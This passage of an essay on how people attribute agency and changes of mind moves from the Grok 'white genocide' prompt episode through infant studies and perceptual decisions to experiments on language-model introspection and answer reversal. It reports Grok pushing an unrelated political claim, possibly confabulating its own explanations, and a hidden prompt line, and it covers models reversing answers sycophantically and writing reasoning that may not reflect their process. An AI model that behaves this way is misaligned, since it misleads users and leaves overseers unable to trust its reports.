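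That gap makes it difficult to say how much of the behaviour was Grok's own. If the instruction told the bot to bring up South Africa in every reply, the case resembles remote control. If the instruction covered only one topic, the person supplied the opinion and the model's processing caused it to appear in unrelated replies. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), which covers a later episode, Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics, argued that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts and are only predicting the next word. An instruction can therefore change a model's output in ways its writer did not choose.

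Before xAI commented, Grok's own replies seemed to explain its behavior. When Fortune's reporters asked for an explanation, Grok replied that "my creators at xAI" had instructed it to accept the claim as real. Another reply included a supposed instruction to reflect this view "even if the query is unrelated", which would mean the off-topic replies were deliberate. Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* reports a warning that Grok could have invented the text. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, doubted that the wording was real but thought Grok had roughly worked out what happened from the available evidence.

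That evidence included what users were saying. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's Grok AI is spamming X users* (2025) reproduces an explanation in which Grok cited a post on X from the same day as evidence that Musk had influenced the instruction. Grok could read users' guesses about the cause, and its answers then looked like a confession. The agreement between Grok and its users was therefore weak support for either's explanation.

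xAI's statement is better evidence, since the company could inspect the prompt, but it was also an interested party. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recalls that in February 2025 the company had blamed a single employee for another change to the prompt, which stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Publishing the prompts did not fully solve the problem either. After Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, an explanation posted by the bot quoted a line from its system prompt as part of the cause. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that this line was missing from the history of the published prompts. Users who had checked the public list would have had no reason to suspect it.

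### Dividing the cause between a person and an AI

People who know that someone gave an AI system an instruction must still decide how much of the result to attribute to the person and how much to the system. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied this in five experiments with online participants from Britain and the United States. All participants read a short story in which a person and an AI system both contribute to the hacking of bank accounts, and money is lost. They then rated each party separately, from 0 to 100, on how much it caused the outcome and how much blame it deserved. The two parties' ratings did not have to add up to 100.

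The second experiment varied who made the decisions, with just over 50 people reading each version.

| Who decided | AI: cause | User: cause | AI: blame | User: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User asked for money, AI chose the hacking | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose the goal and the hacking | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

When the user specified everything, people held the user mainly responsible, even though the AI carried out the theft. When the AI chose the method, they held the AI more responsible than the user. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal made no significant difference. People seem to have cared much more about who decided on the harmful act than about who wanted the money.

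Even when the user dictated the plan, people gave the AI a rating of 62 for causing the loss. This doesn't necessarily mean that they saw it as an agent, because a remote-controlled car that breaks a window also causes the damage. Blame is closer to a judgment of agency, and the AI's blame rating fell further, from 74 to 47, when the user rather than the AI chose the hacking.

The third experiment swapped the roles, with the AI giving the instructions and a human doing the hacking. When the AI dictated both the goal and the method, people rated the human at 84 for causality and the AI at 56. When the AI only asked for money and the human chose to hack, the ratings were 93 and 27. People therefore excused an AI for acting on orders much more than they excused a person. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less autonomous. People may treat an instruction to a person as a request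 that the person could refuse, and an instruction to an AI as closer to direct control.

The story always involved a crime, so we can't tell from it whether people would divide the credit for a harmless change of course the same way. In the version where the AI chose to hack, it also broke a norm and was closer to the loss than the user was. Either of these could have raised its scores.

Two further experiments added parties that a user might not think about. One included a developer who had either ignored security test results or failed to run the tests. People judged the developer a major cause. In the version where the user had only asked for money, including the developer significantly lowered the ratings of the user but left those of the AI largely unchanged.

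The other experiment divided the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, participants rated the tool 78 for causality and the language model 69. They rated the user 25, compared with 51 when the story described a single AI system, although the user made the same request in both versions. Participants knew about every party from the start, whereas Grok's users had formed their opinions before xAI told them about the change to the prompt.

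## Causes inside the system

Pfungst had good reason to stop crediting the horse Hans with arithmetic once he found that Hans was following a signal from outside. But finding that a system's movements start inside it is not enough to show that it is an agent. A clock runs on an internal spring or battery, and nobody thinks it decides when to strike. It is still tempting to treat anything that starts its own movements as an agent. People have long seen self-movement as a mark of living things, and infants draw conclusions from it in their first year.

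### Aristotle on animals that move themselves

Book VIII of Aristotle's *Physics* argues that there has always been motion. Animals look like a counterexample, because an animal can lie still and then get up and walk although nothing has pushed it. Aristotle imagines an opponent asking why, if motion can begin from nothing in an animal, it could not have begun in the same way in the universe as a whole.

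Aristotle replied that some part of the animal's body is always moving, perhaps because of its surroundings, and that such movements can stir its thoughts or appetites, which then move the whole animal. He gave the example of animals that sleep while they digest a meal, then wake and move about as the nourishment spreads through their bodies. Someone who came across the sleeping animal would see it get up for no apparent reason, because the outside cause had acted hours earlier.

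He also argued that nothing can move itself as a whole, since it would have to give and receive the same motion at once, like someone teaching and being taught the same lesson. A self-mover must therefore have one part that causes motion and another that is moved. Suppose that A moves B, and B moves C. A and B together still move themselves without C, but B and C do not move without A. The motion starts with A, which must be unmoved, or something else would have to move it.

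In an animal, the unmoved part is the soul. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s De Motu Animalium* (2025), Aristotle thought movement starts when an animal perceives something it wants. Its body heats up (or cools down, if the thing is unpleasant), and this reaction, which he called desire, produces the forces that move its limbs. The animal's awareness of the object starts the movement, not the object itself, so a bone across the road draws a dog only if the dog notices it and wants it.

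Aristotle traced all motion back to an eternal unmoved mover, since animals stop, start and die and so cannot explain motion that never ends. That conclusion depends on his view that everything in motion needs a mover, which modern physics rejects. But his point that every seemingly spontaneous animal action has earlier causes outside the animal doesn't depend on that view. If having such causes ruled out agency, no animal would be an agent.

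### What infants accept from a self-moving box

Michotte showed viewers a rectangle that stretched forward and then drew in its rear, like a caterpillar. Parovel reports that the viewers were surprised and, unprompted, described an animal crawling. The same movement can change how children explain a collision. Schlottmann and colleagues showed three- to seven-year-olds one square touching another, which then moved off. The children were more likely to choose a picture of a chase over one of a kicked ball if the squares moved like caterpillars.

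Lemaire and Vallortigara (2022), in *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)*, report that newly hatched chicks preferred an object that had started moving on its own to one set in motion by a collision. Kominsky notes that this result failed to replicate, although other researchers have twice replicated a related finding that chicks prefer objects that change speed.

Luo, Kaufman and Baillargeon (2009), in *Young Infants' Reasoning About Physical Events Involving Inert and Self-Propelled Objects*, tested what infants aged 5 to 6.5 months expect of a box once they know whether it can move by itself. Baillargeon, Wu and colleagues (2009) describe the procedure in a chapter of *The Origins of Object Knowledge*. The box was covered in red felt, and a lace skirt hid its motor. One group of five-month-olds saw a gloved hand hit the box, which then slid behind a screen and came back. The other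 group saw the box start moving while the hand lay still.

The experimenters then removed the screen. In one test, the box hit a wall and came back. In the other, the wall was further away, and the box turned back at the same place without touching anything. Infants who had seen the hand hit the box looked longer when it turned back by itself. Infants who had seen it start by itself looked about equally long at both events, as if the box could also reverse on its own.

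Equal looking times could also mean that the self-moving box had confused the infants. To check this, the researchers showed other infants a box that seemed to pass either under a table or through a solid block. Those who had seen the box start by itself looked longer when it passed through the block, so they evidently still had expectations about what it could do.

From this and similar experiments, Baillargeon and colleagues conclude that infants credit a self-moving object with internal energy that it can use to control its motion. Infants also accept that such an object can stay put when something hits it, or hang in the air without support, although most things that can move by themselves can't hover. Infants can't know how a box would do this, so Baillargeon and colleagues suggest that their explanation is general and doesn't include a mechanism.

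### What they expect to find inside

Infants seem to expect some objects that move by themselves to have something inside. In *Young Infants Have Biological Expectations About Animals* (2013), Setoh, Wu and colleagues showed eight-month-olds that various objects were hollow. The infants reacted as if this were odd when the object had moved by itself and either had fur or had also behaved like an agent, for example by interacting with a person. Self-movement alone did not produce this reaction.

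Kominsky repeated part of this with ten-month-olds, using a furry puppet and a feathered one. One moved back and forth by itself, and a person's hand moved the other in the same way. The infants looked longer when the self-moving puppet turned out to be hollow, so they seemed to attribute the other puppet's motion to the hand.

Infants at this age apparently discount an object's motion when a hand carries it, but not when another object knocks it away. When a plain box struck a furry puppet and the puppet moved off, infants looked longer if the puppet was hollow than if the box was. They treated the puppet as the one that should have something inside, even though only the box had started moving by itself.

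Setoh and colleagues' title suggests that infants expect something biological inside. Kominsky, Shafto and Bonawitz (2021), in *There's something inside*, asked 92 four-year-olds to choose among three "X-rays" of each puppet, which showed clockwork, biological insides or nothing. Thirty-one children chose the empty X-ray for the puppet that a person moved, and 20 chose it for the self-moving puppet, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Across both puppets, children chose clockwork 74 times and biological insides 59 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same children did better than chance at matching clockwork to a motorcycle and biological insides to a sheep. They may have thought that a self-moving thing needs some inner cause without having a view on whether it was an animal or a machine. Kominsky and colleagues also consider that four-year-olds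 may have met furry mechanical toys.

### Moving by itself without being an agent

Baillargeon and colleagues argue that infants do not treat every self-moving object as an agent. In one experiment they review, 12-month-olds watched a furry green blob repeatedly move by itself to the same toy. After the toys swapped places, the infants looked equally long whichever toy the blob approached, so they had apparently not credited it with a preference. Other infants saw the blob first face a point midway between the toys, then turn towards one of them before setting off. These infants looked longer when it later went to the other toy. The blob moved by itself in both versions, but it looked as if it had chosen a toy only when it turned first.

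Baillargeon and colleagues suggest that infants had no more reason to see a goal in the blob that always took the same path than in a ceiling fan, which also moves without anyone pushing it. An experiment by Csibra fits this. When a box always went around an obstacle on the same side, 6.5-month-olds did not expect it to go straight to its target once the obstacle was gone. They did expect this if the box had gone around the left and right sides in turn.

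Infants also seem less ready to attribute a preference to an object when something outside it might have caused its movement. Five-month-olds who saw a box approach a cone instead of a cylinder expected it to prefer the cone later. They did not expect this if the box had a long handle that ran out of sight at the side of the display, but they still did if the handle was short and ended in view. The infants saw nobody holding the long handle, but they could not rule out that someone out of sight was using it to move the box.

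An object can also seem like an agent without moving. In another study, 14-month-olds watched a box "converse" with an experimenter by beeping in reply. The box never moved, and the infants apparently expected it to fall when a hand let go of it in mid-air. But after it had beeped when one toy appeared and not when another did, the infants looked longer when it beeped at the other toy instead.

Chvykov raised a similar objection in his discussion of the moving point. His group at MIT had also considered whether things look like agents because they seem to generate forces internally, which he compared to an unmoved mover. He doubted that this was the same as his own idea about mistakes. He could imagine an internal force guiding a particle perfectly through a maze, and the particle would still look like an automaton.

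This was a thought experiment that relied on his own impression. The blob results support the part about inner forces, since the blob moved itself to a toy and infants still did not treat it as wanting the toy. They do not support the idea that a mistake is what was missing, since neither the blob that turned towards a toy nor the box that went around either side of the obstacle made one. If someone moved the walls of Chvykov's maze and the particle at once took the best new route, it might look like an agent without making a mistake.

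Everyday machines show more simply that an inner cause is not enough. On many staircases, a button turns the light on and a timer turns it off, say after 120 seconds. The switch has an internal state *s*, the number of seconds left:

*s* falls by 1 each second, and the light goes off when *s* = 0.

When the light goes off, nothing outside the switch has changed. The cause is entirely internal, yet nobody supposes the light has made a decision. Someone who came in after a neighbour had pressed the button would see the light go off for no visible reason, much as Aristotle's sleeping animal gets up long after its meal. A clock striking noon is a similar case, but with a longer gap between the winding and the sound.

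### Where a cause is and whose it is

Suppose a caretaker turns off the same light when the stairs are empty. The caretaker acts on a goal and on what they have noticed, and would have left the light on if someone had still been climbing, whereas the timer would have turned it off anyway. Both causes are internal, one to the caretaker and the other to the switch, but only the caretaker's act depends on a goal and on information about whether it has been met.

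Whether a cause lies inside a system's boundary is a separate question from whether it is the system's own. For agency, a cause counts as the system's own if it works through the system's goals and information, so that different goals or information would have led to different behaviour.

| | Inside the system | Outside the system |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own | Hunger and a memory of the food bowl send a dog to the kitchen | An alarm clock wakes the person who set it |
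| Not its own | A muscle spasm jerks someone's arm | A beacon turns every robot that passes |

A cause can be inside a person without depending on what they want. An arm spasm would happen whatever the person wanted, while an alarm clock, which is outside the sleeper, goes off when it does because the sleeper wanted to get up then.

Ownership is sometimes a matter of degree. A smoker who is trying to quit may light a cigarette because of a craving, which is both the smoker's own desire and something the smoker is fighting. As with mistakes, an observer must also have some idea of the system's goals before applying the test. The test can then show that a movement was not the agent's doing, even if it began inside the agent's body.

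### Delgado's bull

In the 1960s, the Spanish physiologist José Delgado stood in a bullring facing a bull with an electrode in its brain. When the bull charged, Delgado switched on the electrode with a radio transmitter, and the bull broke off its charge. A spectator who knew nothing about the electrode might have thought the animal had changed its mind.

On the reading that made the demonstration famous, the current calmed the bull's aggression, and the bull stopped because it no longer wanted to attack. The psychologist Elliot Valenstein argued instead that the current forced the bull to turn, so it could not keep charging however aggressive it was.

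The bull's stopping fits both explanations, but other behaviour could distinguish them. A calmed bull should be able to walk straight ahead, and if it turned, the direction should depend on what was around it. If the current was forcing the bull to turn, the bull should keep turning while the current was on, whether or not there was anyone to attack, and might charge again as soon as the current was switched off. Valenstein's explanation also assumes less, because it only requires the current to interfere with the bull's movement, whereas the claim about aggression needs separate evidence of what the bull was inclined to do.

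On both readings, the current acted inside the bull's brain and Delgado's transmitter turned it on from outside, so the location of the cause doesn't help settle the dispute. The readings differ in what the current did. If it forced a turn, the movement was no more the bull's own action than a spasm is a person's. If it removed the urge to attack, the bull acted on its own inclinations when it stopped, although Delgado had altered them. Even then, the bull had not reconsidered anything, so it would be misleading to say that it had revised a decision.

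### Adding a concept to a language model

Researchers can now change a language model's internal calculations and then ask the model whether it detected the change. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation before it produces the next word. Researchers can add their own numbers at any layer.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes how this works in Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google. The researchers give the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "bread", and record the 5,376 numbers at one position in layer 37. They then subtract the average they get from 100 unrelated words. The difference, **v**, is roughly what is special about bread. Later, while the model is processing some other text, they change its numbers **h** at the same layer to

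**h** + 4**v**.

The text does not mention bread. The researchers then ask the model whether it detects an inserted thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used 50 concepts this way, and later studies have extended the list to several hundred.

A correct answer doesn't by itself show that a model noticed the added concept. Adding the numbers for a concept also makes a model more likely to talk about it, so a model might mention bread without having noticed anything. To address this, the researchers in *Latent Introspection* (2026) first confirmed that a Qwen model brought up cats while they were adding their "cat" numbers. In the main experiments, they stopped adding the numbers before the model wrote anything. The concept could then affect the answer only through traces left in the model's stored activity,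 much as pressing the button on the stairs affects the light two minutes later.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes another test, in which researchers added a concept to a model's internal numbers at one of ten positions in a text and asked the model to say which. All three models they tested did better than the 10% expected from guessing, even when the researchers shuffled the labels on the positions. When they instead added random numbers of the same overall size, accuracy fell below chance, so the models were not just reacting to a disturbance. Accuracy was also low when they wrote the concept's name into the text at that position and left the internal numbers alone, so the inserted concept had an effect that reading the word did not.

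These are favourable conditions. For each model, the researchers chose the layer and strength that gave the best accuracy on separate trials, and kept the 300 concepts that worked best. The settings for Gemma also had the highest success rate. Beating 10% under these conditions shows that the ability exists, but doesn't show that a model would usually notice.

The way researchers count answers also affects the detection rate. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports tests with 821 concepts on Qwen and Llama models. Strong insertions often made the models produce garbled or irrelevant text, and the researchers excluded those answers from the detection rate. In an invented example, 40 of 100 answers make sense and 10 of those report an inserted thought. The detection rate is then 25%, although only 10% of all answers report one. A detection rate is also hard to interpret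 without the number of false alarms, so some trials in the ten-position study contained no inserted concept.

The researchers who used 821 concepts scored noticing separately from naming. A model that reported detecting something might name the right concept, name a wrong one or give no details. The researchers concluded, as their title indicates, that noticing does not depend on what the concept is. A person can similarly feel that something is off without knowing what. But noticing alone is not evidence of agency, since a car's warning light also comes on when something inside has changed, and it may not indicate what.

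### Input or internal cause

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) describes an insertion as code that intercepts the numbers at one layer, adds the concept and passes the result to the remaining layers. Whether the insertion is an input or an internal cause depends on what we count as the system.

If the system is the model as its developers released it, the researchers' code is outside it and the concept is an input that arrives by an unusual route. The concept is also an input if the system is only the layers after the insertion, because every number those layers receive is an input, including the ones that come from the text. But if the system is everything that happens between the user's question and the answer, the code is part of it and the concept is an internal cause. A user who asked the same question twice and got an ordinary answer and then one about bread would have to explain the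 difference by the system's internal state. The user and the researchers could agree about every number in the calculation and still disagree about whether the cause was internal.

Moving the boundary changes much less about whose cause it was. The researchers chose the concept and when to add it, and the model did not arrive at it by reading or reasoning. In that respect, the concept was no more the model's own than the current was the bull's. But the model's answer also depends on the question and on its own processing, so a report that something has been added can be a product of that processing even though the concept was not.

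## What makes an internal change a change of mind

The current in Delgado's bull and the timer on the stairs both acted inside a system, but neither the bull nor the light changed its mind. To change its mind, a system must have a goal, plan or judgment that guides what it does. It must give this up because something, such as new evidence, seems to count against it, and whatever replaces it must guide what the system does next. The evidence can be misleading, since people also change their minds for bad reasons.

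### Plans that resist reconsideration

Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), asks why people form intentions about the future when they could wait and decide at the time. One reason is that they may have little time to think when the moment comes. The other is that they need to coordinate with each other and with their own later plans. Someone who intends to fly home on Sunday can work out how to get to the airport, and can rule out the afternoon limousine because it clashes with meeting a friend.

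An intention can do this only if it stays in place, so Bratman counts resistance to reconsideration as a defining feature of intention. Donald Davidson had compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best given what one knows now, which suggests that any relevant news reopens the question. Bratman objects that reconsidering takes time and effort and can upset other plans.

Someone who plans to see a play has to reconsider if they learn that the theatre has closed, but has no reason to if they hear that the play is even better than they thought. A less clear case is when they arrive and find that the tickets cost more than they expected. Bratman thinks it can be reasonable to buy one anyway, even if they would have gone home had they thought it over. Whether people reconsider in such cases depends mostly on habit, because they seldom deliberate about whether to deliberate, so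 a change of mind doesn't have to begin with a decision to think again.

A person can also keep an intention and change only the means, as Romeo does when a wall blocks his way. Bratman treats such adjustments as typical of someone who still has the intention.

Resistance to change is not enough to make something an intention. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 also resists change, since at 19 degrees it carries on with whatever it was doing. But an intention also shapes other plans, which a thermostat doesn't have. Someone who intends to fly home, for example, plans the rest of the weekend around the flight.

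### Four ways to miss a play

Suppose a woman is walking to the theatre when she turns round and goes back the way she came. Any of these could have happened:

- She reads on her phone that the tickets cost twice what she expected, and decides that the play isn't worth it.
- She is thinking about work, forgets why she came out, and heads home as she does every evening.
- She hears a band behind her and follows the sound, still meaning to see the play.
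- The crowd outside the theatre sets off a panic that drives her back, though she still thinks she should go in.

Only in the first case has she reconsidered and changed her mind. When she forgets, the intention disappears without her revising it. When the band distracts her or panic overrides her, she still has the intention, but it no longer controls where she walks. If a friend rang to ask about the play, the woman who forgot and the woman who followed the band would probably turn round again, but the woman who had decided against going would not.

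People usually treat forgetting as a mistake, but dropping a plan without reconsidering it may not always be a failing. Stanford News' *Humans make plans to gain autonomy over their lives, Stanford scholar says* introduces Bratman's work with the blame people feel when they forget a long-scheduled meeting. *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* (Makowski, 2016) proposes a separate norm, "plasticity", mainly for plans that people abandon without reconsidering them.

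Panic can also lead to a change of mind. If it makes the woman think about how miserable she would be inside, and she gives up the play for that reason, she has changed her mind. Conversely, the ticket price might shock her so much that she wanders home in a daze. The news would then have caused her to turn back, but not by giving her a reason to. On the standard causal theory of action, mental states must cause an action "in the right way", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes causal chains that fail this condition as the theory's most serious problem.

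### A hand that swerves to the other target

Changes of mind are easier to study when they take less than a second. Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009), in *Changes of mind in decision-making*, had three people watch a patch of moving dots while holding a handle. Some of the dots moved together to the left or right, and the rest jumped about at random. The share that moved together, called the motion strength, varied from none to about half. The participants pushed the handle to a left or right target, 20 centimetres away, to show which way they thought the dots were moving. They could watch for up to two seconds, but the dots vanished as soon as the hand left its starting place.

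The hand usually went straight to a target. Sometimes it set off towards one target, swerved and finished at the other. This is puzzling because the person saw nothing new after starting to move. If they already had the evidence for a better answer, they could have used it in their first choice.

Resulaj and colleagues explain this by delays in the nervous system. Signals take time to travel from the eye to the parts of the brain that weigh them, and a decision takes time to become a movement. In this experiment the delays totaled 300 to 400 milliseconds, so the last few hundred milliseconds of dots came too late to affect the first choice. The brain could still process them while the hand was moving.

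The motion of the dots supported this explanation. Because it was partly random, even a display that moved right overall had moments that favoured left. The early motion tended to favour the person's first choice. On trials where the hand later swerved, this early support was weaker, and the motion just before the hand moved favoured the other target. This counts against the alternatives that people were reconsidering old evidence or correcting a slip of the hand.

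### Two bounds

The model behind this explanation keeps a running total of evidence, which starts at zero. Each millisecond adds a random amount with a variance of 1 and an average of *μ* = *kC*, where *C* is the motion strength and *k* is the person's sensitivity to it. If the total reaches an upper bound, +*B*, the person chooses right, and if it reaches −*B*, they choose left. Leaving out small biases towards one side,

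P(first choice is correct) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−2*μB*</sup>)

average decision time = (*B*/*μ*) tanh(*μB*).

For one participant, the best-fitting values were *k* = 0.30 and *B* = 13.2. With these values, when 12.8% of the dots move together, the first choice is correct about 73% of the time and takes about 160 milliseconds of accumulation, plus about 320 milliseconds of delays.

After the first choice, the total keeps changing as the remaining evidence comes through. The model has a second bound on the other side of zero. If this participant first chose right, when the total reached +13.2, the hand swerved left only if the total then fell to −10.1 before a deadline. Otherwise the first choice stood. For the other two participants, the second bounds were −6.0 and −12.5.

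Someone who cared only about the final answer would have waited for all the evidence and reversed if the total even slightly favored the other option. These people needed stronger evidence than that to reverse, so they did not treat their first choice as merely provisional. This is something like Bratman's resistance to reconsideration, though it protects a judgment for a fraction of a second instead of a plan for a weekend. Van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues found the same extra demand for evidence in all four of their participants (*A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, 2016).

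Reversing a movement also takes effort. In *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making* (Burk, Ingram and colleagues, 2014), three of four people changed their minds less often when the targets were further apart. Bratman makes a similar point about plans, that a better option isn't always worth the trouble of switching. In the same experiment, a force that resisted the hand as it crossed between the targets made no clear difference, but it may have been too weak. Burk and colleagues couldn't tell whether people demanded more evidence before changing their minds or stopped considering it sooner.

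### How often people reversed

Resulaj and colleagues plot the rate of reversals for each motion strength but give no overall rate. Most reversals corrected an error, and all three people were more accurate at the end of the movement than at the start.

In the fitted model, corrections outnumber new errors because the late evidence usually favours the true direction. For the participant above, at a motion strength of 12.8%, the model implies a reversal after about 41% of wrong first choices but only 7% of right ones. Right first choices were more common, so a wrong choice is corrected on about 11% of trials and a right one is changed to a wrong one on about 5%. When the motion is very strong, corrections become rare again because there are few errors to correct.

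Rates in other experiments vary widely. Burk and colleagues saw reversals on 1–5% of trials when changing was easiest, and thought the 2009 rates were higher because those participants traded accuracy for speed differently. Van den Berg and colleagues counted changes on 2.0–8.8% of trials. Their participants could also switch between high- and low-confidence targets, and did so more often than they switched direction, so some became more or less sure without changing their answer.

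In a different task based on brightness, *An initial 'snapshot' of sensory information biases the likelihood and speed* reports that answers changed on 24% of trials. The changes corrected errors on 18.5% of trials and spoiled correct answers on 5.4%, raising accuracy from 67% to 80%.

### A mistake, a late input and noise in one decision

If the dots are moving right and the hand sets off to the left before swerving right, the first choice was a mistake, because the person was trying to judge the direction correctly. The swerve also depended on a late input. That input would be hidden from an onlooker who saw the screen go blank, because the onlooker would not know that evidence from it was still arriving in the brain.

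Noise in the dots and in the nervous system also contributed. The model fitted to the same participant would still produce a reversal on about 20% of trials if the dots had no overall direction.

The person still changed their mind. They were reaching for one target because of a judgment, gave up that judgment when the evidence turned against it, and reached for the other target because of the new one. The mistake, the late input and the noise were all parts of this process. Unlike a muscle spasm, the noise moved the hand only by affecting how the evidence added up. When the dots have no direction, the person reverses because they mistake noise for evidence, but they are still revising a judgment, though for a poor reason. So an observer who finds that one of the three explanations is correct has not ruled out agency.

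A change of mind doesn't seem to require late input. Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, showed 11 people the dots for 800 milliseconds and told them to respond only after the dots had gone. The participants reversed their choice on 3% of trials. In 82% of these reversals, they had waited for the dots to disappear as instructed, and 72% of that group of reversals came more than 450 milliseconds after the dots vanished, which is too late for the delays to explain.

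The reversals mostly followed slow first responses, unlike in earlier studies. Atiya and colleagues suggest that an uncertainty signal in the brain equally excites the groups of cells for both choices, which gives the losing group a chance to catch up. Their simulation reproduces the pattern, but they did not record brain activity, and the reversals could also have come from people thinking back to the dots.

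Recordings from rats also point to internal noise. *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions* tracked a rat's provisional choice from its brain cell activity as it listened to clicks. In one region, the provisional choice switched often, even though the side with more clicks so far seldom changed.

In the dot experiments, people revise a judgment because of evidence about the question, but their goal of judging the dots correctly stays the same. Resulaj and colleagues say their model would need additions to cover changes that depend on memories or new values, as the change made by the woman going to the theatre might. They also suspect that the same mechanism underlies changes of mind about propositions, but they did not test this.

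### When a language model reverses an answer

Researchers can hide a language model's first answer from it, which they cannot do with a person. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city. A second prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx", and asked for a final answer. It also included advice from a fictional language model with a stated accuracy of 50–100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was also "xx".

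The main tests used 2,000 questions and Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. The table shows how often the model's final answer differed from its first.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| None | about 12% | 0% |
| Average, including agreeing advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The figure of about 12% follows from the others, because hardly any answers changed after advice that agreed with them. In that condition the language model had no earlier answer to revise and no new information. A language model usually picks its answer partly at random, according to the probability it gives each option. If it gives one of two options 90%, two independent answers will differ 18% of the time. A user who saw both answers might think the model had changed its mind, when it had only answered the same question twice.

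When the prompt shows the first answer, the model has something to keep or give up, and it changes that answer much less often than when the answer is hidden. In a test with an easy question about even numbers, the researchers replaced the first answer with a wrong one, and the model changed it 74.5% of the time, so it was not simply copying. The effect also depended on whose answer it was supposed to be, since the model changed an answer attributed to another language model at nearly the same rate whether it was shown (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%).

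This looks like resistance to reconsideration, but seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, without any new evidence. Resistance to reconsideration need not have that effect, since a person can stick to an intention to see a play without coming to think the play is any better. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the displayed answer serves as a substitute for the evidence that first led to it. Relying on the answer in this way could be sensible when the evidence is no longer available, but here the question was still in the prompt.

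The language model's response to advice was partly reasonable. It changed its answer more often when the adviser was supposedly more accurate, and less often when it had been confident in its original answer. But opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while agreeing advice moved it by close to the right amount.

The clearest evidence for this is the point at which it switched answers. With two options, a rational answerer should switch only if the opposing adviser's accuracy is higher than its confidence in its own answer.

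| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch below a confidence of | Usually switched below a confidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

These figures are for hidden first answers. An adviser that was right half the time, no better than a coin flip, was usually enough to reverse an answer that the model had held with a confidence of 0.7. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see those answers. All of these models are now well behind the best ones, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

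### Pressure, evidence and stated reasons

A user who asks "are you sure?" gives a language model no new reason to change its answer, but a user who supplies a relevant document may. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates these two kinds of message and finds that models taught not to give in may also stop responding to evidence. The imaginary adviser falls between the two, since it offers no argument but its stated accuracy is a kind of evidence. A reversal after an objection isn't necessarily a fault. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the user may have found a real flaw.

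Other work from 2026 looks more closely at what a language model is committed to. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) varies what the model sees before it receives advice that disagrees with it. The model sees its full earlier reasoning, only its conclusion, empty filler of the same length, or a worked solution, in its own voice, for a wrong answer. A control without the advice helps separate the advice's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. The conclusion in the title of Kumaran's *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) fits the earlier finding about displayed answers.

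A system can change its answer without changing its judgment. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), researchers told eight language models to answer only from a document that contradicted the correct answer. The models gave the document's answer 95–99% of the time. This shows that they followed the instruction, but they could have done so without believing the document, just as a student can accurately summarise a textbook she thinks is wrong.

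Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes they write "wait" and start again, which can look like a change of mind. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) sets a stricter test for genuine insight by comparing versions of a model saved during training. A shift counts only if earlier versions failed at the problem and rarely shifted, and if the current version's answers are more often correct when it shifts.

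*AhaPro* (2026) cites evidence that such shifts do not necessarily improve performance and that some steps that look like reflection may be decorative. It therefore treats the written reasoning as further behaviour to explain rather than a faithful record of the model's internal process. A model might write that it has found an error when something else, such as the user's disagreement, has already determined the new answer. To show that the model revised its answer for the reason it gave, researchers would need to change that reason and see whether the answer changed too.

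## Whether agency is only what the observer cannot predict

Researchers need some access to how a system works to find out whether it revised an answer for the reason it gave. On one sceptical view, people call a thing an agent only because they cannot predict what it will do, so an observer with complete access would see no agency.

### A mind to the user, a bug to the programmer

The argument for this "ignorance view" runs roughly as follows:

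1. When people cannot explain or predict what a system does, it seems to them to have made a choice.
2. When they understand a system well enough to predict it, it seems mechanical.
3. One observer may understand a system that another does not.
4. So a system has agency only relative to an observer, and only while that observer cannot predict it.

A user whose program keeps malfunctioning may feel that it is working against them and swear at it, while the programmer who wrote it sees a bug. Similarly, the characters in a video game seem less like agents as the player learns their habits. People would look like automata to a being that could predict everyone perfectly.

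The view applies only when the observer has no useful model of the system and cannot even assign probabilities to what it will do. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. The view therefore does not imply that a die seems to choose how it lands. Nobody can say which face will come up, but everyone knows that each has a one in six chance, which is a useful prediction over many throws.

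Steps 1 and 2 are psychological claims about when things seem to be agents, whereas step 4 is a claim about what agency is and does not follow from the other steps. A square tower can look round from far away, but this does not show that towers have no shape of their own. Anyone who accepts step 4 has to show that only the observer's ignorance separates agents from other things.

### Spinoza's stone

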